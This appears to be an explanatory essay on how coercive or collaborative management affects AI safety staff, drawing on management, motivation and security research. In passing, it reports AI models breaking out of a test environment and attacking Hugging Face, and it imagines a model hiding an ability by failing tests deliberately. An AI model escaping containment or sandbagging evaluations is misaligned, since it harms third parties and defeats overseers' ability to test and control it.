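# How management style affects the commitment of safety staff at AI developers

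## What safety teams do and how they are managed

Safety staff are the engineers and researchers at an AI developer whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its models. Their managers differ in what they explain, monitor, punish and leave to staff's judgement, and this mix is a manager's oversight style. (AI researchers also use "oversight" to mean the supervision of models, which is a separate subject.) Style could matter more here than in a job with countable output, because a manager can see that a test ran but has much more trouble seeing how hard anyone looked for a result the company did not want.

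### The work

Much of the work is testing. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while one at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent. Every model the policy covers first goes through automated tests. If those leave doubt, OpenAI does a "deep dive", which may involve human experts. A Capabilities Report presents the findings and anything that affects how to interpret them. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could still happen, the protections against each, and how well those protections work.

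These tests can change what a company does within days. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming model, Astra. It released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at that level, with stronger protections to match.

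Alignment researchers study whether a model does what people intend, and how to tell if it doesn't. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe such jobs in unusual detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026. Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning, and looked for the cause of a decline in it among Astra-class models. Wang co-led a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni ran alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave.

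Other staff watch a model once it is in public use. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes "platform safety" teams that write the usage policies, monitor users and models, take enforcement action, and pass what they learn to the teams upstream. Safety staff also produce the documents that accompany a release. The best known is the system card, a public account of a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, also commits it to a formal model report.

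Safety staff also answer questions from outside evaluators, which are independent organisations, such as METR, that a developer lets examine its models or safety practices. Korbak was METR's technical contact after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The job is delicate because the evaluator learns little without candid answers, and those answers may touch on things the company wants to keep secret.

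### Who directs them

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more than once in 2026, so any chart of its structure applies only to a particular date. Researchers take their day-to-day direction from a line manager, who answers to a research lead. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. An early version of OpenAI's framework had made that team responsible for researching, evaluating, monitoring and forecasting catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cyber. Responding to the Financial Times report in August, a spokesperson said that the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

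A month earlier, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described one executive in charge of both. If this is right, the executive to whom safety researchers ultimately report is also responsible for the research that produces the models they test.

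For security, OpenAI's governance framework lists screening of employees and contractors, regular training, logged and restricted access to unreleased models, and internal monitoring for "anomalous activity". These measures apply to all personnel, but they especially affect people who need the unreleased models for their work and who talk to outsiders about them. The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni concerned the handling of sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. Korbak and colleagues maintain that they acted in good faith, within their jobs and within the norms of the time.

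Two committees sit above the managers. The internal Safety Advisory Group reads the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the protections are sufficient, and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a deputy. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, and company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The chief executive holds the decision rights, meaning the formal power to approve, delay or block a training run or a release, but the board can overrule those decisions.

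*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and separates three roles: an owner for each risk, board-level oversight of senior management, and an audit function free from peer pressure. OpenAI's subject leads are something like risk owners, and it has the board committee. Its Safety Advisory Group is not an audit function in this sense, because company leadership appoints the chair and appoints the members for one-year terms.

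### Coercive and enabling rules

The most useful distinction between management styles is whether their rules are enabling or coercive. It comes from research unrelated to AI, Adler and Borys's *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996). Enabling rules help people master their tasks, while coercive rules are meant to force effort and compliance from people whom management does not trust to supply them. Earlier studies of written rules had produced conflicting results. In one study, of an electronics firm and a radio station, more formal procedures were associated with more absence, more stress and a greater wish to leave. Studies of technical professionals found that rules left people less alienated on balance, because the rules clarified their jobs. Adler and Borys argued that the results conflicted because researchers had measured how many rules there were and neglected what kind.

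To tell the two apart, they took four features from the design of machines:

- Repair: can the people doing the work fix the procedure when it breaks down?
- Internal transparency: do they know the reasons behind it?
- Global transparency: can they see where their own task fits into the whole?
- Flexibility: can they depart from it when a step makes no sense?

One organisation in the study was proud of its certificate under ISO 9000, an international quality standard. Its engineers wrote procedures and gave them to workers without explaining the reasons behind them. Management wanted an audit trail, so the workers had to sign the procedures. The workers thought their superiors were covering themselves, and they increasingly used secret work-arounds. Another organisation discovered that engineers under time pressure were quietly skipping steps in the procedure for changing a design. A task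 force found that some of those steps were safe to skip in some cases. It replaced the single procedure with four, and added guidance on choosing between them, so that engineers could skip those steps openly.

Adler and Borys treat the number of rules and the type of rules as separate dimensions, and they expect good attitudes wherever the rules are enabling, whether there are many or few. At NUMMI, for example, a California car plant that used Toyota's methods, the rules specified in great detail how to do each job. The workers timed themselves, wrote the methods together with their supervisors and had strong incentives to propose changes. "I follow the procedure we've laid out because it makes sense," one of them said.

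So a strict rule can be enabling if staff understand it and can contest it. Suppose nobody may copy an unreleased model without a second person's approval. This rule is enabling if managers explain which thefts it prevents and there is a known way to get it amended when it blocks a legitimate test. It is coercive if managers email it to staff with a warning about consequences and no reason. Managers can also change a rule's type by how they use it. One company in the article built a tracking system to make its engineering changes easier to follow, but within months some managers were using it to badger their own engineers and disparage rival departments. A senior manager stepped in and insisted that the procedures were "tools, not weapons".

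The same distinction can be applied to the people who enforce the rules, which gives two styles of oversight. In coercive oversight, managers secure compliance through threats, surveillance or unexplained orders, while in collaborative oversight they explain the rules, let staff shape them and treat disagreement as useful information. OpenAI's written safety policy has some of the enabling features. The company commits to documenting the advisory group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. However, a written policy is weak evidence of how staff are managed in practice, as the tracking system showed.

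The theory has limits that matter for safety staff. Adler and Borys based it on other people's studies and a handful of cases, largely from manufacturing and engineering, and did not test it. They also think the enabling type is unavailable where an organisation's goals diverge from those of its employees. Safety staff and their employer may agree that the model should be safe but disagree about when to release it, and it is unclear whether that counts as a divergence of goals. A later article by Adler, *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy*, challenges both the pessimistic and the hopeful accounts of bureaucracy. Most managers probably fall somewhere between the two styles, and the same manager may shift between them under pressure.

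### Four outcomes that look alike

People who argue about management style often confuse four ways that staff might respond to it. Compliance is doing what an instruction requires, as far as anyone can check. Commitment is the willingness to put in effort and judgement beyond what a manager can order or check. Passive resistance is withholding effort, information or cooperation without openly refusing an instruction. Voice is telling someone with the power to act about a problem, a doubt or a disagreement.

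An engineer whose manager tells her to run forty test tasks on a new model shows compliance by running all forty. If she notices that the model's failures look oddly deliberate, staying late to find out whether it is hiding an ability shows commitment. Letting it go because she no longer wants to help the people she works for is passive resistance, though the log would still show forty completed tasks. Taking her suspicion to the head of safety is called voice.

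Silence means knowingly withholding a relevant concern. It overlaps with passive resistance, but the motive can be different, since a frightened engineer may care a great deal about the work and still say nothing. Voice is not evidence of disloyalty, and the people who complain most may well be the most committed. Adler and Borys listed employee voice among the conditions for a well-functioning bureaucracy so that an absence of conflict would not be mere acquiescence.

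A chilling effect occurs when people speak up less after seeing someone else punished, whatever the punishment was for. Korbak and colleagues believe that their dismissal is having this effect at OpenAI. The company says that it encourages critical debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Both claims could be true, because staff who do not know why a colleague was dismissed have to guess, and may speak up less even if the dismissal had nothing to do with raising concerns.

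### One unfinished evaluation, managed twice

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on Thursday. The team testing for biological risk has finished its automated tests and six of the ten planned sessions in which experts probe the model by hand. The results so far are close to the threshold. The executive who chose the release date has told the team's manager that it will not change.

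Release dates tend to leave little time for this work. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer can model the risks and set its thresholds before the final model exists, which leaves measurement and the open-ended search for unforeseen dangers to the end. The manager now has to tell the team what to do. In both versions, the report is due on Wednesday at noon.

The coercive manager says the date is not up for discussion, the team should write the report from the six sessions, and missing the deadline will be raised in performance reviews. She gives no reason for the date and asks people to keep the matter out of the shared channels. She checks whether the file arrives on time, who has been working late and who has been messaging whom. The record shows an evaluation marked "complete" and a result below the threshold. It contains nothing about the four missing sessions or the engineer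 who objected to leaving them out.

The collaborative manager says who set the date and why, admits which parts of the reasoning she does not know, and explains that neither she nor the team makes the final decision. She asks which of the four remaining sessions could change the conclusion, and the team picks two to run by Wednesday. Someone suggests treating the threshold as crossed and applying the stronger safeguards, as OpenAI reports having done when it could not rule out that models had crossed a threshold. The manager checks whether the team chose the right two sessions and has a colleague from another team reread the borderline transcripts. The record shows that eight of ten sessions took place, how close the results came to the threshold, what the missing two might have shown, who disagreed and why, and who accepted the remaining risk.

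Both managers have a report by noon on Wednesday, so they comply equally, and the model may ship on Thursday in either case. The collaborative manager can still overrule everyone in the room. Her approach takes the team half a day of argument and produces a document that would look awkward if it leaked. Under the other manager's approach, the advisory committee has to judge a result without knowing that it rests on six sessions, unless someone on the team decides to tell them.

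The collaborative manager could also be the stricter of the two. She might require every report that leaves the team to list all unfinished tests on its first page, even when a deadline is close. Her staff would know the reason for the rule and could argue for changing it.

Supporters of collaborative management think that safety staff who are trusted, given reasons and included in decisions will put in effort and raise warnings that managers can't get by giving orders. Others favor strict control because they think the secrets are too valuable and the models too dangerous to leave much to individual discretion, and that firm rules and close checks are safer than relying on goodwill. A third view is that what safety staff do depends mainly on pay, career prospects and who has the power to stop a release, and less on management style.

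## The case for collaborative management

Supporters of collaborative management think that a developer needs safety staff who want to find problems, since nobody can order an engineer to be bothered by an odd result at six in the evening. They also think that threats and surveillance make people want this less. (The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 also defend high-trust work.)

Psychologists and economists have given different reasons for favoring collaborative management. Psychologists think control weakens people's interest in the work itself. Economists think a manager who imposes control reveals what she believes about the worker or the task, and the worker draws conclusions from that.

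### What people need in order to care about their work

The psychological account is self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed at the University of Rochester. In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (2000), they argue that everyone has three innate psychological needs: competence, the sense of being able to do things well; relatedness, the sense of belonging with other people; and autonomy, the feeling of acting by one's own will. They expect people to motivate themselves in workplaces that meet these needs and to become apathetic and alienated in workplaces that thwart them.

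Ryan and Deci use "autonomy" to mean that a person endorses what she is doing, not that she acts independently. They cite research on Korean and American samples in which autonomy was associated more with collectivist attitudes than with individualist ones. By this definition, an engineer can follow a very strict procedure autonomously if she agrees with it, which fits well with Adler and Borys's view that detailed rules can be enabling.

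The theory grew out of experiments on intrinsic motivation, which is doing something for the satisfaction of doing it. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) describes a classic experiment that Deci reported in 1975. College students worked on an interesting puzzle for a set time, some paid and some unpaid. Afterwards they had a free period in which nobody was paid. The students who had worked unpaid then played with the puzzle significantly more and reported more interest in it. Deci's explanation was that the paid students had come to see the money as the cause of their behaviour, so they had less reason to carry on once it stopped.

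According to Ryan and Deci, later studies found the same damage from threats, deadlines, directives, pressured evaluations and imposed goals. Choice, opportunities for self-direction and acknowledgement of people's feelings had the opposite effect. Praise also helped, because it made people feel competent, but only if they also felt they were acting freely. Praise is therefore likely to do little to motivate engineers whose manager dictates every step.

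Eisenberger and Cameron disputed that rewards undermine intrinsic motivation in general. In response, a 1999 meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies' results) found that tangible rewards reliably undermine it when people expect them and must perform the task to get them. Deci and Ryan co-wrote the meta-analysis, so it isn't an independent assessment.

If deadlines reduce commitment, both teams in the biological-risk example will be less committed, but the collaborative manager limits the loss by letting her team choose which sessions to run.

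### Work that nobody finds interesting

A lot of safety work is dull. Someone has to rerun the tasks that crashed, read hundreds of transcripts and fill in the log. Ryan and Deci are explicit that people can be intrinsically motivated only by activities that interest them, so for the dull parts they ask how far a person has adopted the reason for the task as her own. They call this internalisation, and they arrange its degrees along a scale. An engineer with a test log to fill in might be anywhere on it:

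- Amotivation: she sees no point in the log and goes through the motions.
- External regulation: she fills it in because her manager checks.
- Introjected regulation: she fills it in because she would feel guilty otherwise.
- Identified regulation: she thinks a complete log matters.
- Integrated regulation: keeping honest records is part of what she thinks a good scientist does, and it fits with the rest of her values.

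At the far end lies intrinsic motivation, where she simply enjoys it, which for a test log is a lot to ask.

Ryan and Connell found that schoolchildren's behaviour differed with their reasons for working. The more that children worked because of outside pressure, the less interest and effort they showed, and the more they blamed others, such as the teacher, when things went badly. Children who worked out of guilt or pride put in more effort, but they were more anxious and coped worse with failure. Those who thought the work important also put in more effort, and they enjoyed school more and coped better. If adults are similar, guilt is a poor way to motivate a safety team, because its job includes finding its own mistakes.

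Managers may be able to move people along the scale by giving them a meaningful reason for a task and supporting their autonomy and relatedness. In a 1994 laboratory experiment, Deci and colleagues found that doing this for a boring task promoted internalisation. People in the controlling conditions internalised less, and the internalisation that did occur tended to be driven by guilt.

Most of this evidence concerns children, students and patients, so it supports claims about safety researchers only indirectly. Ryan and Deci cite one study of employees, which they conducted with Baard, in which people whose needs were satisfied at work performed better and felt better. But a boss may well give more freedom to people who already perform well, so this correlation can't establish which came first. Field studies of monitoring and autonomy are a better guide to real jobs.

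### The hidden costs of control

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the idea with real money in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They put participants into anonymous pairs, each with a "principal", who stands in for the boss, and an "agent", who stands in for the worker. The game goes like this:

1. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none.
2. The principal either leaves the agent free to transfer any amount, including nothing, or imposes a minimum. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game.
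3. The agent chooses a transfer. Each point costs the agent one point and gives the principal two.

Agents had to name one transfer for the case with a minimum and one for the case without, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's choices.

A purely selfish agent gives nothing when left free and exactly the minimum when the principal imposes one. The principal should always impose one on such an agent, because a minimum of 10 raises the principal's payoff from 0 to 20.

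Real agents behaved differently. In the version with a minimum of 10, they gave about 23 points on average when left free and about 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum. Because the principal receives double what the agent gives, principals who imposed the minimum received about 35 points on average, 11 fewer than those who didn't. About seven in ten principals in this version left the agent free.

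The weakest control reduced contributions the most. With a minimum of 5, agents gave an average of about 25 points when free and about 12 when controlled. With a minimum of 20, the averages were about 27 and 25, so the higher guarantee made up for nearly all of the lost goodwill. If this carries over to management, the worst choice is a check that offends staff but is too weak to secure much from them.

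Falk and Kosfeld also asked agents how they felt about the control. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Self-determination theory would predict the complaint about freedom. But agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum than when the principal chose it. The minimum limits the agent's freedom equally in both cases, so a good part of the offence seems to come from who imposed it and why.

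### Control as bad news

Bénabou and Tirole explain this without assuming that anyone dislikes control as such. In their model, a perfectly rational worker knows that the manager has information he lacks, perhaps about how hard the task is or how likely he is to succeed at it, so he infers what she believes from the choice she made. They call this the "looking-glass self", a term from the sociologist Charles Cooley.

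Their worked model is about bonuses. The worker makes an effort if

θ(V + b) ≥ c

where θ is his chance of success, V is what success is worth to him, b is the bonus the manager pays him if he succeeds, and c is what the effort costs him.

In a made-up example, a worker values success at 10 and needs an expected gain of at least 6 to make the effort. His chance of success is either 0.8 or 0.4. The manager knows which, but the worker has only a rough impression. If the chance is 0.8, his expected gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8, more than the 6 he needs, so he will try without a bonus as long as he is confident enough of succeeding. If the chance is 0.4, his expected gain is only 4, so he has no reason to try. A bonus of 5 for success would raise it to 0.4 × (10 + 5) = 6, which is just enough.

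Suppose the manager offers the bonus. A manager who rated the worker highly would not have needed to, so the worker infers that his chance of success is 0.4. He still makes the effort, because the bonus compensates him for it. But when the next task of the same kind comes without a bonus, he believes that trying is worth 4 to him and doesn't bother. Without the first offer, he might have stayed confident and tried. In the full version of the model, a manager with a low opinion of the worker sometimes bluffs by offering nothing, so the absence of a bonus is only partly reassuring.

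A manager with bad news is more eager to offer the bonus because she expects the worker's impressions to be discouraging too. Bénabou and Tirole call this the trust effect. They prove that, in equilibrium, a larger bonus makes effort more likely in the short run but is associated with the worker having a lower opinion of the task, both now and later. The proof holds whether the manager has private knowledge about the difficulty of the task or the ability of the worker.

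If employees' ability matters more to profits when they make decisions than when someone watches them closely, an employer will delegate to the people she rates highly. Employees will therefore take delegation as a compliment and close monitoring as a sign that she thinks less of them.

Threats can also backfire. In one extension of the model, the manager threatens to punish poor work but can't always detect it, and the worker knows in advance whether he is likely to be caught. If he expects to be caught, the threat makes him work harder. If he doesn't, the threat only does harm, because he infers from its severity how tempting the alternative to good work must be. The article's example is a teenager whose parents strictly forbid smoking but aren't there to enforce the ban.

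This is perhaps the best argument for collaborative management, because managers do not see most of what matters in safety staff's work. The argument assumes only one thing about human nature, which is that people wonder why their managers do things.

This holds only if the manager knows something relevant that the worker doesn't, and is more inclined to use control when what she knows is bad. Without the second condition, incentives can strengthen motivation. Bénabou and Tirole expect the gap in knowledge to matter more in new occupations than in standardised ones. Safety research is new, and although its staff often understand a test better than their managers do, the managers know how firm the release date is, what the executives will do with the report, and whether a bad result could change anything. When a manager orders a team to skip four sessions and gives no reason, the team may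 conclude that senior management doesn't intend to act on the result, which is deeply demotivating for evaluators.

The conditions also explain why some controls should be harmless. OpenAI applies its access logs and monitoring to all personnel. If a manager would have logged everyone anyway, logging a particular engineer doesn't reveal what she thinks of him. But if she starts to log only the engineer who objected last week, everyone on the team will understand that his objection was the reason.

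The model also complicates the case for collaborative management. Managers use the strongest incentives on the people they expect to work least. An observer who compares workers may therefore find that strong incentives go with poor work and conclude that they do harm, when the work would have been worse without them. Bénabou and Tirole make this point about rewards, and it applies equally to surveys in which closely managed teams are less committed.

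### Losing an argument and staying committed

Safety staff don't make the final decisions, so they will lose some arguments however they are managed. Supporters of collaborative management answer this with what management writers call fair process. People judge how a decision was made separately from whether they like it, and they will accept one they dislike if someone listened to them first and then explained the reasons.

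On the economists' account, explaining a decision helps because it stops people from guessing at the reasons. If the team in the biological-risk example knows that the date comes from a contract with a customer, it doesn't have to infer that the leadership has stopped caring about the results. Listening helps the manager, who may learn that one of the missing sessions could overturn the conclusion. Even if nothing changes, it may also help the person she listens to, since Ryan and Deci list acknowledging people's feelings among the things that are good for motivation.

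The 1994 experiment on boring tasks partly supports the claim about reasons, but accepting a dull chore is very different from accepting a decision one believes to be dangerous. A courteous meeting won't do much to reassure an engineer who thinks a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and perhaps it shouldn't. Fair process could do harm by making people comfortable with decisions they ought to keep fighting. Its defenders can reply that an engineer who still trusts her managers is more likely to bring them the next piece of evidence. Both effects seem possible, and which one occurs probably depends on whether objections ever change decisions.

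Staff can also tell when a consultation is for show. The collaborative manager in the example offered her team a small but real choice. If she had asked for views on the release date and then announced the date she had started with, the team would have inferred that she didn't mean the invitation and, by Bénabou and Tirole's logic, would take her next one less seriously.

### Do the laboratory results hold up?

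Sceptics can object that Falk and Kosfeld's game is too unlike a real job. Its players are strangers who meet once to share out a small sum, whereas a safety researcher has a career, a salary and colleagues, and can change employers.

Managers and workers in laboratory experiments are strangers, and it isn't clear whether this leads the experiments to understate or overstate the harm monitoring does. The economist Bruno Frey has argued that monitoring does more damage where manager and worker have a personal relationship, because there is more trust to betray. If he is right, the experiments understate the harm. But a manager who works with a researcher for years has many chances to explain herself, and a researcher who knows her well may not take a new check as an insult.

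The main attempt to repeat the experiment provides better evidence on the stakes. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) ran the versions with the two lower minimums four more times, with 476 participants from different student populations. They largely confirmed that some people give less when the principal controls them. But these hidden costs were usually too small to cancel out the benefit of the minimum, so principals who used control generally didn't lose by it, unlike in the original study. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and records the outcome as "mixed".

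Both results can be true at once. Suppose that, without a minimum, four of ten agents would give nothing and the other six would give 30 points each, for a total of 180. A minimum of 10 makes the four selfish agents give 40 points between them. The other six may resent it and give less, but the principal loses only if they cut their transfers by more than 40 points in total, or nearly 7 each. A cut of 5 each would have a hidden cost of 30 points and still leave the principal 10 points better off, while a cut of 10 each would leave the principal 20 points worse off. The outcome depends on how many agents are selfish and how much the others resent the minimum, and both can vary.

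Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which asks people how motivated they would be in various imaginary work situations. The answers were much like the original ones, and people described themselves as more sensitive to control than their behaviour in the game suggested. So the researchers ran the game again with 228 new participants, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits.

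One lesson is that people overstate how badly they would react, so a developer that surveys its safety staff about a proposed monitoring scheme should expect more anger in the survey than in practice. The effect might shrink again as the stakes grew from a few points to a career, but nobody in this experiment had a career at stake, and comparing no money with a little money doesn't settle the question. Neither version of the game closely matches a salaried job. An engineer who stays late to look at a strange transcript is paid the same that day, as in the flat-fee version, but she does give up a real evening.

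Both the original study and the replications found that some people hold back when a manager chooses to control them, but the replications don't support the general claim that trust beats control. Whether the manager loses overall depends on what the control secures. The game favors control more than an evaluation would, because the principal wanted points and a minimum of 10 guaranteed her some. In an evaluation, a minimum number of test runs guarantees the runs but not that researchers examine the results carefully. The agents in the game also had no bad news to report, so their generosity is little evidence of whether a resentful researcher would withhold a warning.

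The comparison has a different result for the two-person rule on copying an unreleased model, because the rule achieves nearly all of what the company wants. It may be worth some resentment, particularly if a single theft would be a disaster.

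## The case for strict control

A security chief or head of research might well want much of safety work to follow rules as strict as the two-person rule on copying models. Strict control here, which need not be coercive, means limiting access to secrets, checking staff regularly and penalizing those who break the rules.

There are four main arguments for strict control. Safety staff know secrets that are dangerous in the wrong hands. A company has to be able to act when its staff disagree. Safety staff can be wrong, or have agendas of their own. And other hazardous industries rely on mandatory procedures, because goodwill is not enough.

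### Secrets that are dangerous to lose

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model, retrain it and remove its protections. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, reviewed nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The review reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses such a model, but not someone who has stolen the weights, so preventing theft is a safety measure as well as a way to protect the business.

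A thief might also want the company's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines the theft of techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Stolen weights provide one working model, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief later trains, if he has the computers and engineers to use it. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who gained two years of progress would need only an eighth of the computing power to reach the same performance.

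Techniques are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable are also quick to explain. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

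Safety staff are particularly exposed because they handle unreleased models, sometimes with the protections switched off, and often need to know how a model was trained to work out why it misbehaves. Their own inventions can also be valuable. One of the report's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and came partly from researchers interested in safety. An adversary who obtained it before publication could have made all its later models more useful.

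### How well developers guard them

RAND published a framework for protecting AI model weights in 2024. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the framework, summarized it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The summary lists 38 ways to attack and describes five levels of security. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime gangs and insiders, and Level 5 is for a developer that is now a state's priority target.

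Outside estimates of where developers are on this scale differ somewhat. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving to Level 3, with a few perhaps starting on Level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Mythos appeared, puts them at roughly Level 3. Neither estimate rests on a published audit, and the speaker noted that companies don't disclose their levels. The Future of Life Institute grades developers on 37 indicators, but none specifically covers the security of weights. If these estimates are right, a well-resourced state could probably steal a leading model, which supports the security chief's urgency.

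The best evidence that staff are the weakest point is the judgement of 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025. The experts rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and processes, as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to states. These ratings were opinions about what attackers could do rather than counts of actual attacks. Many of the leaks the experts worried about were accidental, such as an employee saying too much at a conference. The threat of dismissal may do less to prevent those than a clear explanation of what is sensitive.

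Developers treat their own staff as a possible source of leaks, which is why OpenAI's governance framework includes screening and monitoring. Earlier, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*, the company advertised for an "insider risk investigator" whose duties included analysing unusual activity. The article also cited an April 2024 report that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on its safety team, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner has since said that he removed the sensitive details from the document he shared, and that a memo he wrote about poor security contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

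Developers also cooperate on security. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, describes a mechanism through which the industry body's six members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about threats.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what tighter protection of techniques would involve:

- Levels 1 and 2 consist of basic security and common good practice, with little burden on daily work.
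- Level 3 adds formal classification of information, insider-threat programmes and separated networks.
- Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated facilities that block stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the information she needs, so that few people know everything. This is awkward for safety staff, because an evaluator who sees only her own results may not notice that a colleague's odd finding explains them. Adler and Borys counted a view of the whole among the features of enabling rules, and compartmentalisation removes that view by design.

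The RAND report expects that, at the top two security levels, protecting techniques will conflict with productivity more than protecting model weights will, because a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers but can't do the same with conversations about techniques. The report takes no position on which techniques are worth protecting, so a security chief who cites it still has to justify keeping each one secret.

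### Why economists expect people to need checking

In most jobs the agent, or worker, knows how hard he worked, and the principal, or boss, sees only part of it. If their interests differ, the agent may do less than he agreed to. The standard argument for monitoring is that he will work honestly if

pL ≥ g

where g is what he gains by shirking, p is the chance that the principal catches him, and L is what he loses if she does.

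Suppose an engineer can save an evening, worth $200 to her, by marking a batch of transcripts as read without reading them. If she would lose a $10,000 bonus if caught, a 1% chance of detection is too low to deter her, because her expected loss is only $100. At 2% the expected loss is $200, so she gains nothing by cheating. The manager could get the same result by leaving the chance at 1% and doubling the penalty. Checking takes people's time and threatening a larger penalty takes very little, so on this calculation severe penalties seem more efficient than frequent checks.

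*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this theory on employees at a company that raised money by telephone. The callers earned more when more people agreed to donate, so they had a reason to record pledges that nobody had made. To catch false pledges, the company phoned back some of the supposed donors. For the experiment, it varied how many false pledges it appeared to catch at different call centres. It also secretly audited more calls than the callers knew about, so the researchers could measure the cheating that seemed to the callers to go unnoticed.

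When the checks appeared to slacken, a significant fraction of callers cheated more, as the theory predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't change their behaviour. Those who cheated more tended to think the company treated its employees badly.

Supporters of strict control can cite this result as evidence that some people cheat when they think nobody is looking, and can add that a manager doesn't know in advance who they are. Supporters of collaborative management can reply that good treatment seems to partly replace monitoring. But callers weren't randomly assigned to be treated well or badly, and people who are inclined to cheat may also be inclined to think poorly of their employer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the effect of monitoring than about the effect of treatment.

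It also provides little evidence about the hidden costs of control, because the company never announced a change of policy. The callers noticed only that it was catching fewer false pledges. Nobody told them that management had begun to trust them more, so they had no gesture of trust to repay.

Monitoring can also work with highly skilled staff. In *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*, Gosnell, List and Metcalfe tested four practices on airline captains over eight months: monitoring, feedback, targets and incentives that benefited a good cause. Captains improved on the targeted fuel-saving measures, especially with monitoring and targets. Their job satisfaction also rose, which is evidence against the view that professionals always resent being measured.

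An airline can measure fuel, and a company can phone a donor to ask whether she made a pledge, but a manager can't easily find out whether an engineer thought hard about a strange transcript. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of their work. Monitoring improved quality only when the incentives were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual either way. It had no effect on theft, and about 10% of participants stole.

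A good monitoring scheme for safety staff would therefore try to check more directly whether they are paying attention. Airport security does this by inserting fake images of weapons into screeners' X-ray images. A developer could plant transcripts with known faults among the real ones and count how many its reviewers find. This would work for familiar faults but would not show who is likely to notice a new one.

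### Acting when staff disagree

Safety staff will often disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and some decisions can't wait for agreement. If AI agents break out of a test environment at night, whoever is on duty needs to be able to shut them down without calling a meeting.

A head of research can also point out that it would be a bad idea to give every member of a team a veto. Suppose a team has 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that an acceptable model is too dangerous to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them objects is

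1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

so the team would block nearly two-thirds of acceptable releases. Colleagues who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be well above 5%. The same arithmetic applies to leaks. If any of 20 people can publish a dangerous technique, the most optimistic one effectively decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

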